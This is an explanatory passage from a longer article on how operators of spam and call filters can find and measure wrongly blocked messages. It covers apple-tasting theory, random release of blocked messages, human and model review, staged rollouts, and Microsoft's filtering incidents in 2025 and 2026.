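If 30% of appeals succeed, and wrongly blocked senders are as likely to appeal as correctly blocked ones, then 30% of all blocks were wrong. If wrongly blocked senders are 10 times as likely to appeal, the figure is about 4%, and if they are 100 times as likely, it is about 0.4%. The operator can't tell from appeals alone which case applies, so it also has to check a sample of the blocks that nobody appealed.

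## Finding the mistakes that nobody reports

Complaints and appeals reveal only some wrong blocks, so an operator has to look for the rest. It can deliver a few of the messages it would have blocked, have people review a sample of blocked messages, or send test messages through the filter. The results also help train the filter, because a filter trained only on delivered messages can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

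### Learning only from delivered messages

Computer scientists call this problem apple tasting. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, introduced the name in 1992, and they used it again for a longer paper in 2000. In their example, someone sorting apples must either taste each one or throw it away. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the sorter finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Spam filters get the same one-sided feedback.

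In these papers, "positive" means accepted, the reverse of its meaning in spam filtering. A "false positive" is an unwanted message that the filter delivered, and a "false negative" is a wanted message that it blocked.

Suppose people want 80% of the messages from each sender in a group. After a sender's first three messages, the filter blocks that sender if most of the delivered messages were unwanted. By chance, about 10% of these senders will have at least two unwanted messages among their first three. The filter blocks them and never unblocks them, because it gets no more evidence about them. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because if 80% of a sender's messages are unwanted but most of the first three happen to be wanted, the filter keeps delivering the messages and the sender's record soon gets worse.

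*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that a filter can get stuck like this even if it starts with a random sample of labeled examples. In the proof, a tenth of the items share no features with the rest, and accepting them is right by only a small margin. Random noise in the starting sample can therefore lead the filter to reject them. Evidence about other items can't correct this, so the losses keep growing in proportion to the number of items. By the same logic, a clinic is most at risk if its calls are unlike any other caller's.

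### What one-sided feedback can cost

Helmbold and colleagues found a way to adapt an ordinary learning program to this problem. The adapted program sometimes accepts, at random, an item it would otherwise reject. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the guarantee for this method:

expected number of mistakes ≤ M+ + 2√(T · M−)

T is the number of messages. If the original program learned whether each message was wanted, it would deliver at most M+ unwanted messages and block at most M− wanted ones.

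With T = 10,000, M+ = 20 and M− = 4, the original program makes at most 24 mistakes. With one-sided feedback, the limit is 20 + 2√40,000, or 420.

The square root comes from balancing unwanted messages delivered against wanted messages blocked. Suppose that, with probability p, the program delivers a message it would otherwise have blocked. This lets through at most T × p unwanted messages. The program also blocks about 1/p wanted messages, on average, before it discovers each of its M− errors, or M−/p in total. The sum of these two numbers is smallest when p = √(M−/T), which is 2% here. Each number is then 200, and adding M+ gives 420.

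If a wrong block is λ times as bad as a missed unwanted message, the best value of p, the share of would-be-blocked messages the program releases, becomes √(λM−/T). When λ is 9, that share is 6%. An operator that worries more about losing wanted mail should therefore release more of these messages as an experiment, at least while its filter is still learning.

The best release rate falls as traffic grows. With a million messages and the same M+ and M−, the best rate is 0.2% and the limit is 4,020 mistakes, or 0.4% of messages, compared with 4.2% before.

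These limits are worst cases, and a real filter may do much better. Helmbold and colleagues also proved a lower limit for problems that are hard enough, and for the values in the first example it is only 10 mistakes. But the guarantee assumes that some rule separates wanted from unwanted messages perfectly, which is never true of real mail. Raman and colleagues removed that assumption and showed that the best learner makes at most 3√(L · T · log T) more mistakes than the best fixed rule, where L is the number of mistakes that the hardest sequence of messages can force on the best learner with full feedback. If L is 4 and T is 10,000, the limit is about 1,800 extra mistakes, which is too many to reassure an operator.

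Their paper also shows which mistakes are hard to find. A learner can identify one unwanted sender among wanted ones after a single mistake, by delivering a message from that sender. To find one wanted sender among unwanted ones, the learner has to keep delivering unwanted messages, and the number of mistakes grows with the square root of the traffic. An operator looking for a few wanted messages among its blocked ones has this harder task.

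*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) showed that learning without random choices is possible in general, though with a somewhat higher limit on mistakes. Random choices also help a spam filter because spammers can't predict which messages it will release. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose the order of the items. For some problems, the number of mistakes then grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. An operator with a quarantine can choose which stored message to check next, though a phone company can't choose the order in which calls arrive.

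### Do real filters get stuck?

Sculley (2007), in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, tested several methods and found that one-sided feedback could severely impair simple programs that learn only from their mistakes. The apple-tasting conversion requested more labels than it needed. Filters that adjust after close calls as well as mistakes did better without any modification, even though they delivered only the messages they classified as wanted.

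This result and Jiang and colleagues' proof can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Most wanted emails share words and senders with other wanted emails, so evidence from delivered mail corrects many mistakes. The proof concerns a group that shares nothing with the rest. A filter can therefore do well on average while permanently misjudging a few unusual senders, and a test that measures only the average won't reveal those mistakes.

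Jiang and colleagues propose accepting an item when its score plus a margin for uncertainty is above the cutoff. The margin is large for unfamiliar items and shrinks as evidence accumulates. They tested this on ten public datasets covering subjects such as income, credit and customer turnover, but not on email. In one test on customer turnover, the method cut the total loss by 68% compared with learning only from accepted items, but it made no difference in some tests on bank marketing data.

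*Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) uses Thompson sampling. This method picks an explanation at random from those that fit the evidence so far, favoring likelier ones, and acts as if it were true. A filter using it would release doubtful messages often and obvious spam rarely. The method also allows for some errors being worse than others, and it did better than earlier methods on simulated data.

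*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) found in simulations of insurance fraud that a simple version of Thompson sampling, which learns about each group of claims separately, can be slow to learn about groups where fraud is rare. Wanted messages are similarly rare among blocked ones. In the same simulations, an insurer that investigated only the most suspicious claims could keep a wrong model, while an insurer that picked claims at random, with suspicious claims more likely to be picked, learned the correct model.

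### Random release, step by step

Random release means delivering a small random share of the messages that the filter would have blocked. It works as follows:

1. The filter scores a message and decides to block it.
2. Ordinary software checks whether the message belongs to a category that the operator never releases.
3. If not, the software draws a random number and releases the message with a set probability, such as 1 in 200.
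4. It records the score, the release probability, the filter's original decision and what actually happened.
5. The operator finds out whether the recipient wanted the message.
6. It counts each released message as 1 divided by its release probability, here 200.

In the running example, the filter blocks 393,200 messages a day. Releasing 1 in 200 delivers about 1,966 of them, and about six of those are wanted. Six times 200 gives 1,200, the true number of wrongly blocked messages.

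A single day's figure isn't reliable. Usually between 2 and 11 of the released messages will be wanted, so the estimate could be anywhere from 400 to 2,200. Over 30 days, the operator would see about 180 wanted messages, and its estimate would usually be between about 1,025 and 1,375 a day.

| Share released | Unwanted messages delivered a day | Wanted messages seen in 30 days | Margin of error after 30 days |
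|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,920 | 360 | ±10% |
| 1 in 200 | 1,960 | 180 | ±15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 392 | 36 | ±33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39 | 3.6 | Over 100% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many releases. Releasing 1 in 200 adds about 25% to the 8,000 unwanted messages a day that the filter already misses. If the added messages were all calls from unknown numbers, they would cost recipients about $1,100 a day, at the 57 cents each estimated earlier. If they were all junk mail that wastes only three seconds each, they would cost about $33 a day. An operator can limit the total by running random release for one month a year, or only when it plans to change the filter.

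The fifth step is the hardest for mail and calls. Users of the example service report only a quarter of the unwanted messages they receive. If the operator assumed that people wanted every released message they didn't report, it would estimate that the filter wrongly blocks about 295,000 messages a day. So the operator has to ask recipients, for example with a line above the message such as "We nearly blocked this. Did you want it?" Even then, the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

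### How Stripe lets some suspicious payments through

Payment companies can more easily learn which charges were fraudulent, because cardholders dispute charges they didn't make. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explained how Stripe, an online payments company, evaluated its fraud filter by randomly letting through some payments it would otherwise have blocked.

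Manapat illustrated the method with invented numbers. Out of a million payments, the filter scores 100,000 as risky enough to block, but the company lets 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate. Each represents 20 of the 100,000, so the filter would have stopped about 80,000 fraudulent payments and 20,000 legitimate ones. If another 10,000 fraudulent payments had scores too low to block, the filter would catch about 89% of fraud. The company has to wait for this answer, since disputes can take weeks or months to arrive.

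The released payments also help train the next filter. If the current filter blocks all the obvious fraud, the company never learns how those payments would have turned out and can't use them as training examples. Manapat described how a filter retrained a year later on the remaining payments could look much worse, even though nothing else had changed. Counting each released payment 20 times in the training data makes up for the missing cases. The company can also use the same records to test other filters and thresholds without releasing more payments.

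Stripe's more recent article *How we built it* says that the company's filter incorrectly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. It doesn't explain how Stripe measured this, so readers can't tell whether the figure comes from random release.

### Releasing more messages near the threshold

Stripe improved on releasing a uniform 5% of blocked payments by releasing more of those with scores just above the threshold and very few of those with the highest scores. This gives the company more information about the cases it is least sure of, and it costs less because fewer of the released payments are fraudulent.

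Suppose, as in the section on notices, that the tenth of blocks the running example's filter was least sure about contains 80% of its mistakes. That tenth has 39,320 messages, of which 960 are wanted. The other 353,880 contain only 240 wanted messages. For a fixed number of releases, the best release probability in each group is roughly proportional to the square root of its wanted share. Here the doubtful group's wanted share is 36 times as high, so its release probability should be six times as high:

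| | Uniform release | More near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful tenth | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 |
| Other blocked messages | 1 in 200 | 1 in 300 |
| Total released a day | 1,966 | 1,966 |
| Wanted messages released a day | 6 | 20 |
| Typical error in one day's estimate | ±490 | ±345 |

With the uneven rates, the operator can reach the same accuracy in half the time. It also delivers more than three times as many wanted messages.

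Releasing only borderline messages would be a mistake. *Learning noisy linear classifiers via adaptive and selective sampling* describes a filter that accepts every item it would otherwise reject by a small margin. This can be an efficient way to learn where the boundary lies, but it would never reveal wrong rejections made by a large margin. In the running example, 240 wrong blocks a day would stay hidden.

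Very low release probabilities also make the estimates unstable. If the operator released only 1 in 10,000 of the other blocked messages, it would release a wanted one about every 42 days. That single message would count as 10,000 and raise a 30-day average by 333 a day. When Stripe tracked its filter's performance over 90 days, its figures jumped whenever a heavily weighted payment entered or left the period.

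The calculation also assumes that each release is a separate event. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat recommended releasing or blocking a whole payment session together. A phone company should similarly make one random choice for all of a caller's attempts to reach the same person that day. Otherwise, a scammer who called someone 200 times would get through once on average.

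### Limiting the harm of random release

An operator should never release malware, messages that its staff have confirmed to be phishing, or calls from numbers on do-not-originate lists. It also shouldn't release messages from anyone the recipient has personally blocked, since one message from a stalker could do more harm than all the other released messages combined. People at high risk of fraud should be exempt from the whole procedure. The resulting estimate covers none of these groups, so the operator has to check them by other means.

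A label can reduce the harm from filtered messages that the operator releases. For email, the operator can also disable links until the recipient confirms that they know the sender. But a strong warning may persuade people that a wanted message is spam, which would make the estimate of wrongly filtered messages too low. Neutral wording gives a more accurate estimate, so the operator should use strong warnings only for messages that could cost the recipient money.

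The operator can also hold an email for a few hours before releasing it. If other users report the same scam in the meantime, the operator can cancel the release and record the message as unwanted. Leaving canceled messages out of the count would make the filter look worse than it is. A delay makes an urgent email less useful, but the filter would otherwise have blocked it. Calls can't wait, so a phone company could instead send the released call to voicemail and ask the recipient about it afterwards.

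Releasing blocked messages at random puts some people at risk to benefit everybody who uses the filter. Asking each user to opt in would respect their choice, but people who volunteer may receive different mail from those who don't. For ordinary junk mail, it is probably enough to explain the practice clearly and let people opt out, because a junk message typically wastes a few seconds. The operator should ask for explicit agreement before releasing anything that looks like an attempt to steal money.

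### Asking recipients about copies

An operator can avoid most of this risk by asking recipients about blocked messages without delivering them normally. Microsoft did this with Hotmail, its former email service. *Learning at Low False Positive Rates* (Yih, Goodman and Hulten, 2006) describes a program that polled more than 100,000 volunteers daily. Each received a special copy of a message addressed to them and marked it as good or spam. The filter might have put the original in the inbox or the junk folder, or deleted it.

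This largely solves the one-sided feedback problem, because the volunteers judged blocked and delivered mail in the same way. If 100,000 people each labeled one random message from the running example, about 39,300 would be blocked messages, including 120 that the recipient wanted. Releasing 1 in 200 blocked messages at random would take 20 days to find that many.

Yih and colleagues estimated that very roughly 3% of the volunteers' labels were wrong. Some people had marked viruses or phishing emails as good, for example. Even this small error rate would ruin the estimate here, because so few blocked messages are wanted. If volunteers labeled 3% of the unwanted blocked messages as good, about 1,180 messages would be wrongly counted as filter mistakes, on top of the 120 real ones.

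Volunteers also disagreed about identical messages, with 20%, 50% or 80% of them calling a given message spam. A newsletter that one person signed up for can be spam to another. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) concluded that even the best possible filter will do poorly on such mail unless it takes each user's preferences into account. Any reviewer other than the recipient will also judge this mail poorly without knowing the recipient's preferences.

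### Having people or AI models review blocked messages

Staff can also review a random sample of blocked messages. This sends recipients no extra spam, and the sample can include messages too dangerous to release. If each message takes 20 seconds, reviewing 3,000 takes about 17 hours, or $333 at $20 an hour.

A sample of 3,000 messages from the running example would contain about nine wanted ones. A reviewer who mistook 3% of the spam for wanted messages would add about 90 false ones. A second person should therefore check every message the first reviewer marked as wanted, which means rereading only about 100. If the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, about three spam messages would still be marked as wanted. But a convincing scam may fool both people, so they should look up the sender instead of relying on the text.

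Reviewers can also mistake wanted messages for spam. To estimate how often, the operator can secretly mix delivered messages that recipients replied to in with the blocked messages under review. If the reviewer recognizes 90 of 100 as wanted, the operator can divide the number of wanted messages found among the blocked ones by 0.9. This correction is probably too small, since messages that got through the filter are likely to be easier to recognize.

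Even a single reviewer can judge the same item differently on a second reading. For *TxBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting attacks on blockchain programs, one author reviewed 200 transactions without seeing their labels. At least a week later, the same author reread 40 of them and reached the same decision on 87.5%. Emails may be easier to judge than blockchain transactions, but an operator should test that assumption.

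A language model can review far more messages than people can, perhaps every blocked message, and pass the doubtful ones to staff. The main danger is that the model will make the same mistakes as the filter, which is almost certain if the operator trains or tests it on the filter's past decisions.

One task in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated company data, was to find delivery couriers who stole orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built models that treated a risk system's past decisions and confirmed theft cases as the truth, and their results agreed closely with those labels. But 254 of the 456 couriers whom the system had warned but never removed were thieves. The task's instructions had recommended these labels, so the choice wasn't entirely GPT-6 Astra's fault. A mail operator would make the opposite error if it labeled every blocked message as spam, because a model that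 learned to agree with those labels would count the filter's wrong blocks as correct.

### How many messages to review

If a random sample of 3,000 blocked messages contains no wanted ones, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of all blocked messages are wanted. *TxBench*'s reviewer confirmed all 100 legitimate transactions in its sample, but under a slightly different formula the error rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

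Finding a few wanted messages raises the limit:

| Wanted messages found among 3,000 | Best estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 9 | 0.30% | 0.52% |

These figures are shares of blocked messages, not false-positive rates. In the running example, 0.1% of blocked messages would be 393 a day, or less than 0.07% of the 600,000 wanted messages.

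Sampling more near the threshold helps here too. With the uneven split above, the operator would take 1,200 of the 3,000 messages from the doubtful tenth and 1,800 from the rest, and would find about 30 wanted messages instead of nine. It must still weight the two groups separately, or it will greatly overestimate how many mistakes the filter makes.

An average from 3,000 messages is a poor guide to the error rate for particular senders. If clinics sent 1% of the blocked messages, the sample would include only about 30 of theirs. Even if reviewers found no mistakes among those, the error rate for clinics could still be nearly 10%. To make a claim about clinics, an operator has to sample their messages separately.

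Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare, costly mistakes. In the earlier illustration, one in every 1,000 wrong blocks cost $50,000. At the running example's error rate, an operator would have to review about 328,000 blocked messages, on average, to find one of those $50,000 mistakes. The problem is smaller if the mail that filters lose tends to be less important, as *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* suggested it might be, but the Emerald Coast case shows the danger of relying on that tendency.

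A sample also measures errors only for the period it came from. Deng (2026) proved in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that past checks can't guarantee a current error rate without an assumption about how fast that rate can change. Two filters could have identical records through yesterday, even if every block one makes today is correct and every block the other makes is wrong.

Deng solves this by adding an allowance for the age of the evidence. Suppose an operator will tolerate a wanted share of 0.5%, its reviewed messages are 30 days old on average, and it assumes the share can rise by at most 0.005 percentage points a day. The allowance is 0.15 points, so the upper limit from the sample must be 0.35% or less. If it isn't, people decide those cases until there is enough new evidence. In tests on three sets of financial data with simulated checks, this procedure automated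 67% to 84% of decisions. Checking too few cases delayed automation, while checking too many created more work than it saved.

### Test messages

An operator can also send test messages to accounts it controls, as in the SureMail study, and measure a false-positive rate directly. It can test rare but important messages, such as court orders, as often as it likes.

The test results cover only the messages someone thought to send. New test accounts have no history with their contacts, and a filter may come to recognize the test senders. Sending the same court order 3,000 times is closer to one test than to 3,000, because the filter will probably treat every copy alike.

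Calls from real senders can make the test more realistic. Suppose 200 clinics agree to share their call records, and each makes 100 calls a day to patients who have agreed to take part. The phone company can then check what happened to 20,000 calls a day that patients probably wanted. Clinics that volunteer may be better organized than others, and their calls less likely to look suspicious, so the true error rate for all clinics could be higher than the test shows.

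### Clues from senders and recipients

People often reveal a wrong block by trying again, even if they never complain. A caller may try three times in ten minutes, or a blocked emailer may write again from another address. If the recipient answers a later call and talks for several minutes, the earlier block was probably a mistake. But robocallers also call repeatedly, and a sender who thinks the message arrived has no reason to try again.

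Recipients search for messages they are expecting. If someone searches for a clinic's name and the only match is in the junk folder, the operator has strong evidence of a wrong block. But searches can't reveal messages that nobody was expecting, which made up ten of the user's 15 messages in the section on notices.

These clues take little effort to collect, and staff can use them to find and fix specific mistakes. They aren't enough to calculate an error rate, because they depend on whether the recipient was expecting a message or the sender repeated it.

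### Comparing two filters

An operator can run a second filter on the blocked messages and review the ones it would have delivered. Suppose that each day the second filter would deliver 7,840 of the unwanted messages (2%) and 800 of the 1,200 wanted ones. About 9% of the messages under review would be wanted, so reviewers would find mistakes 30 times as fast as they would by checking blocked messages at random.

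Comparing the two filters would not reveal the 400 wanted messages that both blocked. These probably come from the most unusual senders, who most need someone to notice the problem. The operator should therefore use disagreements between the filters to find mistakes to fix, but count mistakes with a random sample.

### Estimating the total from overlap

If two methods find mistakes independently, the overlap between them can show how many both missed. Biologists use the same idea to count fish, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. The formula is:

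estimated total = (found by first method × found by second method) / found by both

Suppose that in one day recipients find 60 wrong blocks by searching, senders report 100, and five appear in both groups. The estimated total is 60 × 100 / 5, or 1,200.

This works only if finding a mistake by one method doesn't make the other more likely to find it. That is rarely true of blocked messages. Suppose recipients were expecting only 200 of the 1,200 messages. Searches find 30% of those, or 60, and senders report 50%, or 100. Neither method finds any of the other 1,000. The overlap would be about 30 messages, so the formula would give a total of 200, which leaves out the mistakes that people couldn't notice.

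An operator should treat such an estimate as a probable minimum. It can improve the estimate by using a random review as one of the methods. For example, if staff find 180 wrong blocks in a random sample and users had reported nine of them, users report about 5% of mistakes. The operator could then multiply the number of later complaints by about 20 to estimate total mistakes, though a multiplier based on nine reports is rough and will change if reporting becomes easier.

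### The privacy of blocked mail

Most blocked messages are spam, which few people would mind a stranger reading. But reviewers are looking for legitimate messages blocked by mistake, which may include medical results, letters from lawyers and messages from family. Reviewers will therefore see some of the most private mail in the sample, and its senders haven't agreed to this.

The best reviewer is usually the recipient, who is entitled to read the message and knows whether it was wanted. Hotmail's volunteers reviewed only their own mail. Mojdeh's University of Waterloo thesis describes software that lets researchers compare filters on people's real mailboxes while seeing only a file of results. Similarly, a language model running on a person's phone or computer could check blocked messages and report only how many seemed wanted. The recipient should be able to see which messages those were.

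When staff have to read blocked mail, the operator can reduce the intrusion by showing them the sender and subject first and opening the full text only if they still can't tell whether the message was wrongly blocked. It should hide the recipient's name, record every access, and delete the review copies after a short period. Staff shouldn't review mail from their own workplace, where a blocked message might concern a colleague's health or a complaint about a manager.

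Blocked calls usually leave no recording to review, so the phone company has only the number, the time and the calling pattern. Its staff can ring the number to find out who owns it, as AT&T's investigators did before blocking, but only the recipient can say whether they wanted the call. Because a list of callers is private, the company should ask in the customer's own app rather than in a text message that someone else in the household might read.

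## Checking a filter over time and letting outsiders check it

Filters often make mistakes in bursts, because one faulty rule can block thousands of wanted messages before anyone notices. A random sample of last month's blocked messages can't reveal errors from a rule the operator introduced this morning.

Yearly averages hide these bursts. Suppose the service in the running example adds a rule that blocks another 2% of wanted messages, then withdraws it after a week. The rule wrongly blocks 12,000 messages a day, or 84,000 over the week. The false-positive rate that week is 2.2%, eleven times its usual level, but the rate for the year rises only from 0.2% to 0.24%.

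### A week of false phishing alarms

Something similar happened in February 2026 at Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organizations. An updated Microsoft rule for detecting dangerous links treated safe links as phishing. Microsoft tracked the incident as EX1227432. IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's updates on the incident, and Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) gives the start and end times.

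| Time (UTC) | What happened, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|
| Feb 5, 12:26 AM | The incident starts |
| Feb 5, 3:32 PM | In the first update, Microsoft is reviewing information from its support staff |
| Feb 5, 5:36 PM | It has put the affected links on a list of allowed links |
| Feb 6, 5:04 AM | It expects that new messages are now safe |
| Feb 7, 2:22 AM | Some customers report more quarantined messages |
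| Feb 9, 11:34 PM | A problem with unblocking some links is holding up the release of messages |
| Feb 12, 12:31 AM | It confirms that the incident is no longer causing new quarantines |
| Feb 12, 2:00 PM | The incident ends |

Microsoft gave its first update 15 hours after the problem began and didn't mention any alarm of its own, so it probably learned of the problem from customers. It first allowed the links it knew about. The rule may have kept flagging others, which would explain the new reports a day later. Microsoft took a week to confirm that the wrong blocks had stopped.

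Microsoft blamed a logic error in a system for detecting new attempts to steal passwords in its preliminary post-incident report, according to *Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026). The error flagged thousands of legitimate links, stopped people from opening links in Teams, and sent administrators false warnings that someone had clicked a malicious link. Further bugs in Microsoft's security software delayed the rollback. The company did not say how many users the incident affected.

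Microsoft's quarantine labeled the legitimate emails as high-confidence phishing, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*. By default, recipients can neither see such messages nor get notices about them. Administrators could release messages one at a time, but most of their attempts to mark a sender as safe had no effect. Some organizations phoned their partners to ask whether emails had arrived.

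### Other bursts at Microsoft

In September 2025, a similar fault caused an anti-spam service to wrongly flag links embedded in other links. Microsoft identified more than 6,000 affected links, according to IsDown's *Some users may be blocked from opening URLs in Exchange Online messages* (2025). Microsoft expected to finish the repair within hours, but then found errors in the unblocking, a separate fault that prevented full recovery, and another set of affected links.

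IBTimes UK lists three earlier incidents. In mid-2024 the service misread the creation dates of some domains, in early 2025 it quarantined legitimate messages, and in May 2025 a machine-learning model marked mail from Gmail as spam.

Another burst of errors hit Outlook.com, Microsoft's free mail service, in November 2026, when a faulty update to the spam rules made it refuse legitimate mail. The problem lasted about 65 hours by Microsoft's account, though one email security company recorded refusals a day before the official start. *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of the cause. DMARC is a public record that tells receiving servers how to check that a domain's mail is genuine. The testing firm DMARKOFF sent a message to 16 mailboxes from a domain without this record, and all 16 refused it. After the firm added the most basic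 record, all 16 accepted the same message.

The rule Microsoft published in its *Announcements* for mail administrators requires such records only from domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day to Outlook.com. The fault therefore affected small senders who had no reason to think the rule applied to them.

| | September 2025 | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 5 days | 7.5 days | About 2.7 days |
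| What the filter did | Disabled links and quarantined some mail | Quarantined mail and disabled links | Refused mail |
| Could Microsoft restore the mail? | Yes | Yes | No, senders had to resend it |
| Did the sender get an error notice? | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

As described earlier, refusing mail had the advantage that senders found out. But the error notice said their authentication records were missing, and many who received it had at least some of those records working. A receptionist would probably have taken the notice for a technical glitch. Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* points out that recipients had nothing to search for.

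Microsoft again found the fault after users complained, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *已修复：微软承认Outlook误拦正常邮件，被拒邮件需重新发送* (2026). These are only the incidents that reached the press, and one company's record can't show whether other operators do better. Microsoft does at least publish updates during incidents.

### Releasing a new rule in stages

After the February incident, Microsoft said it was reviewing how it introduces rules about links. The safest way to introduce a rule is to run it first without letting it act. The software records which messages the rule would have blocked, but still delivers them if the existing filter allows them.

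This trial also avoids one-sided feedback, because recipients can reply to the messages or report them. Suppose the faulty rule in the example would have caught 1,000 phishing emails a day along with the 12,000 wanted messages. About 92 of every 100 messages it flagged would be wanted, so a reviewer would spot the fault within minutes.

Finding a less obvious fault requires a calculation. If a new rule would block 800 unwanted messages and 200 wanted ones that the current filter delivers, it would block four unwanted messages for each wanted one, so it is worth introducing only if λ is below 4.

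Next, the operator should let the rule act on a small share of mail, then on a larger share. The table assumes the rule has the fault described above.

| Stage | Share of mail the rule acts on | Length | Wanted messages wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial without action | None | 1 day | 0 |
| Small release | 1% | 1 day | 120 |
| Wider release | 10% | 1 day | 1,200 |
| Full release | 100% | Until withdrawn | 12,000 a day |

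Even an operator that noticed nothing until the end of the third day would have blocked 1,320 wanted messages instead of 84,000. The small release also tests whether the operator can undo its own blocks, which the silent trial can't test. Staff should withdraw the rule on purpose, release everything it caught, and time how long that takes. In both September and February, Microsoft discovered faults in its recovery process while customers were waiting for their mail.

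Phishing emails keep arriving during the trial, so delay costs money. Waiting a day to block 1,000 fake bank alerts costs about $1,800, at the $1.81 estimated earlier for delivering each one. A week of the faulty rule costs $126,000 if each wrong block costs $1.50. A one-day trial is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a 1.4% chance that the rule has such a fault and that the trial would reveal it. During a serious attack, an operator could shorten each stage to an hour, or quarantine the suspicious messages until it has checked a sample.

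A trial should include a working day, because clinics, courts and offices send little mail at weekends. Even then, the trial can't reveal a fault that depends on mail nobody has sent yet, so the operator still needs alarms after the full release.

### Alarms that can detect a burst

The total number of blocked messages is a poor way to detect a faulty rule. In the example, the faulty rule raises the total from 393,200 a day to 406,200, or about 3%, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary change in the amount of spam.

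Counting blocks for each sender works much better. Suppose a clinic sends 500 messages a day and the filter normally blocks one of them. If wrong blocks were independent, the chance of ten or more in a day would be about one in nine million. At that threshold, an operator watching 100,000 such senders would get a false alarm about once every 90 days. In practice it would get more, because the filter tends to treat all copies of a newsletter alike. Some alarms will also come from correct blocks, for example when a criminal has taken over the clinic's account, so staff should look into an alarm before they release anything.

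This method misses faults that affect many small senders. In November 2026, an office that sent three emails to Outlook.com addresses might have lost one or two of them. The operator should also count blocks by features that senders share, such as the domain a message links to, a missing authentication record, or the rule that blocked the message.

The most useful count may be the number of blocked messages from people the recipient has written to before. Few of these messages are spam, so a rule that suddenly blocks many of them is probably faulty. When this happens, the operator should suspend the rule before investigating. Allowing links one by one, as Microsoft did at first in February, fixes only the cases someone has already found.

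### Restoring the mail and telling people

The operator has to keep blocked messages for longer than it takes to notice a fault and repair it. In February, Microsoft needed seven and a half days to do both. Under Exchange Online's default limit, quarantined spam and phishing emails expire after 15 days, so a message from the first night would have had about a week left when the fault was fixed. Some organizations allow more time. The University of Colorado's Anschutz campus keeps quarantined mail for 30 days, according to CU Anschutz's *Software, Support and Services*. An operator should stop deleting blocked messages as soon as it suspects a fault.

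A new rule should quarantine messages rather than reject or delete them until the operator has measured how often it makes mistakes. If the November update had quarantined mail for its first few days, Microsoft could have released that mail afterwards.

A recipient may not notice a message that was released late, because it can appear in the inbox under its original date, below a week of newer mail. The operator should send each affected person a short list of the restored messages, with the sender, subject and original time of each. If it can't restore a message, it should give the sender and the recipient whatever details it has. The clinic's patient can then at least phone to make a new appointment.

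Such notices also have to reach the people affected. Heaton notes that only administrators of Microsoft's business service could open the official notice about the November fault, although the missing mail belonged to owners of free accounts. The University of Pennsylvania posted a public copy.

### Checking groups of senders separately

A filter can also fail one group of people for years without any burst. This table divides the 1,200 daily mistakes in the running example among three invented groups of senders:

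| Sender | Wanted messages a day | Wrongly blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone the recipient has written to | 288,000 | 29 | 0.01% |
| Another established sender | 288,000 | 547 | 0.19% |
| A sender new to the service this month | 24,000 | 624 | 2.6% |

New senders account for 4% of the wanted messages and 52% of the mistakes. An operator that looked only at the average error rate of 0.2% wouldn't know that a new sender, such as a clinic, loses one message in 38.

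Other groups to check include small senders, callers from abroad, people who write in less common languages, and people who use relay services because they are deaf or have a speech disability. The operator has to sample each group separately.

Checking many groups produces false alarms. If an operator tests 40 groups at the usual 95% confidence level, about two will look worse than average by chance. Requiring the same result in two separate samples reduces this to about one false alarm in ten rounds of testing.

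Paired tests need fewer messages. The tester sends the same message twice with only one thing changed, as DMARKOFF did with the DMARC record. If the record had made no difference, a clean split of 16 refusals and 16 acceptances would arise by chance about once in 600 million tries. That figure assumes the mailboxes were independent, and they all used one company's filter, but the result is still strong evidence from only 32 messages. An operator could test languages the same way by sending a clinic's reminder in English, Spanish and Vietnamese. Detecting a small difference, such as 0.2% against 0.4%, would take tens of thousands of messages.

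### Counting foreign origin against a call

US regulators may encourage phone companies to treat callers from abroad with more suspicion. The FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking in CG Docket No. 17-59* (2025) proposes to improve blocking by considering whether a call came from outside the United States, on the grounds that many illegal robocalls come from abroad.

That may well be useful evidence on average. Suppose a call has a 50% chance of being unwanted before the phone company considers its origin, and that foreign origin is four times as common among unwanted calls as among wanted ones. Foreign origin then raises the odds that the call is unwanted from 1:1 to 4:1, or an 80% chance. This exceeds the 72% threshold calculated earlier for unknown callers, so the company would block the call. But for a customer whose sister lives in Manila, foreign origin may be just as common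 among wanted calls, in which case the chance should stay at 50%.

Blocking software can also count the same evidence twice. US phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to vouch for the number that a call displays, and they already use its ratings in their blocking software. A company gives its lowest rating, C, to a call that enters its network from elsewhere, such as through an international gateway, when it has no relationship with the caller. If a C rating also quadruples the odds, and the software treats it as separate from foreign origin, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. If nearly all foreign calls have a C rating, the correct figure is still close to 80%.

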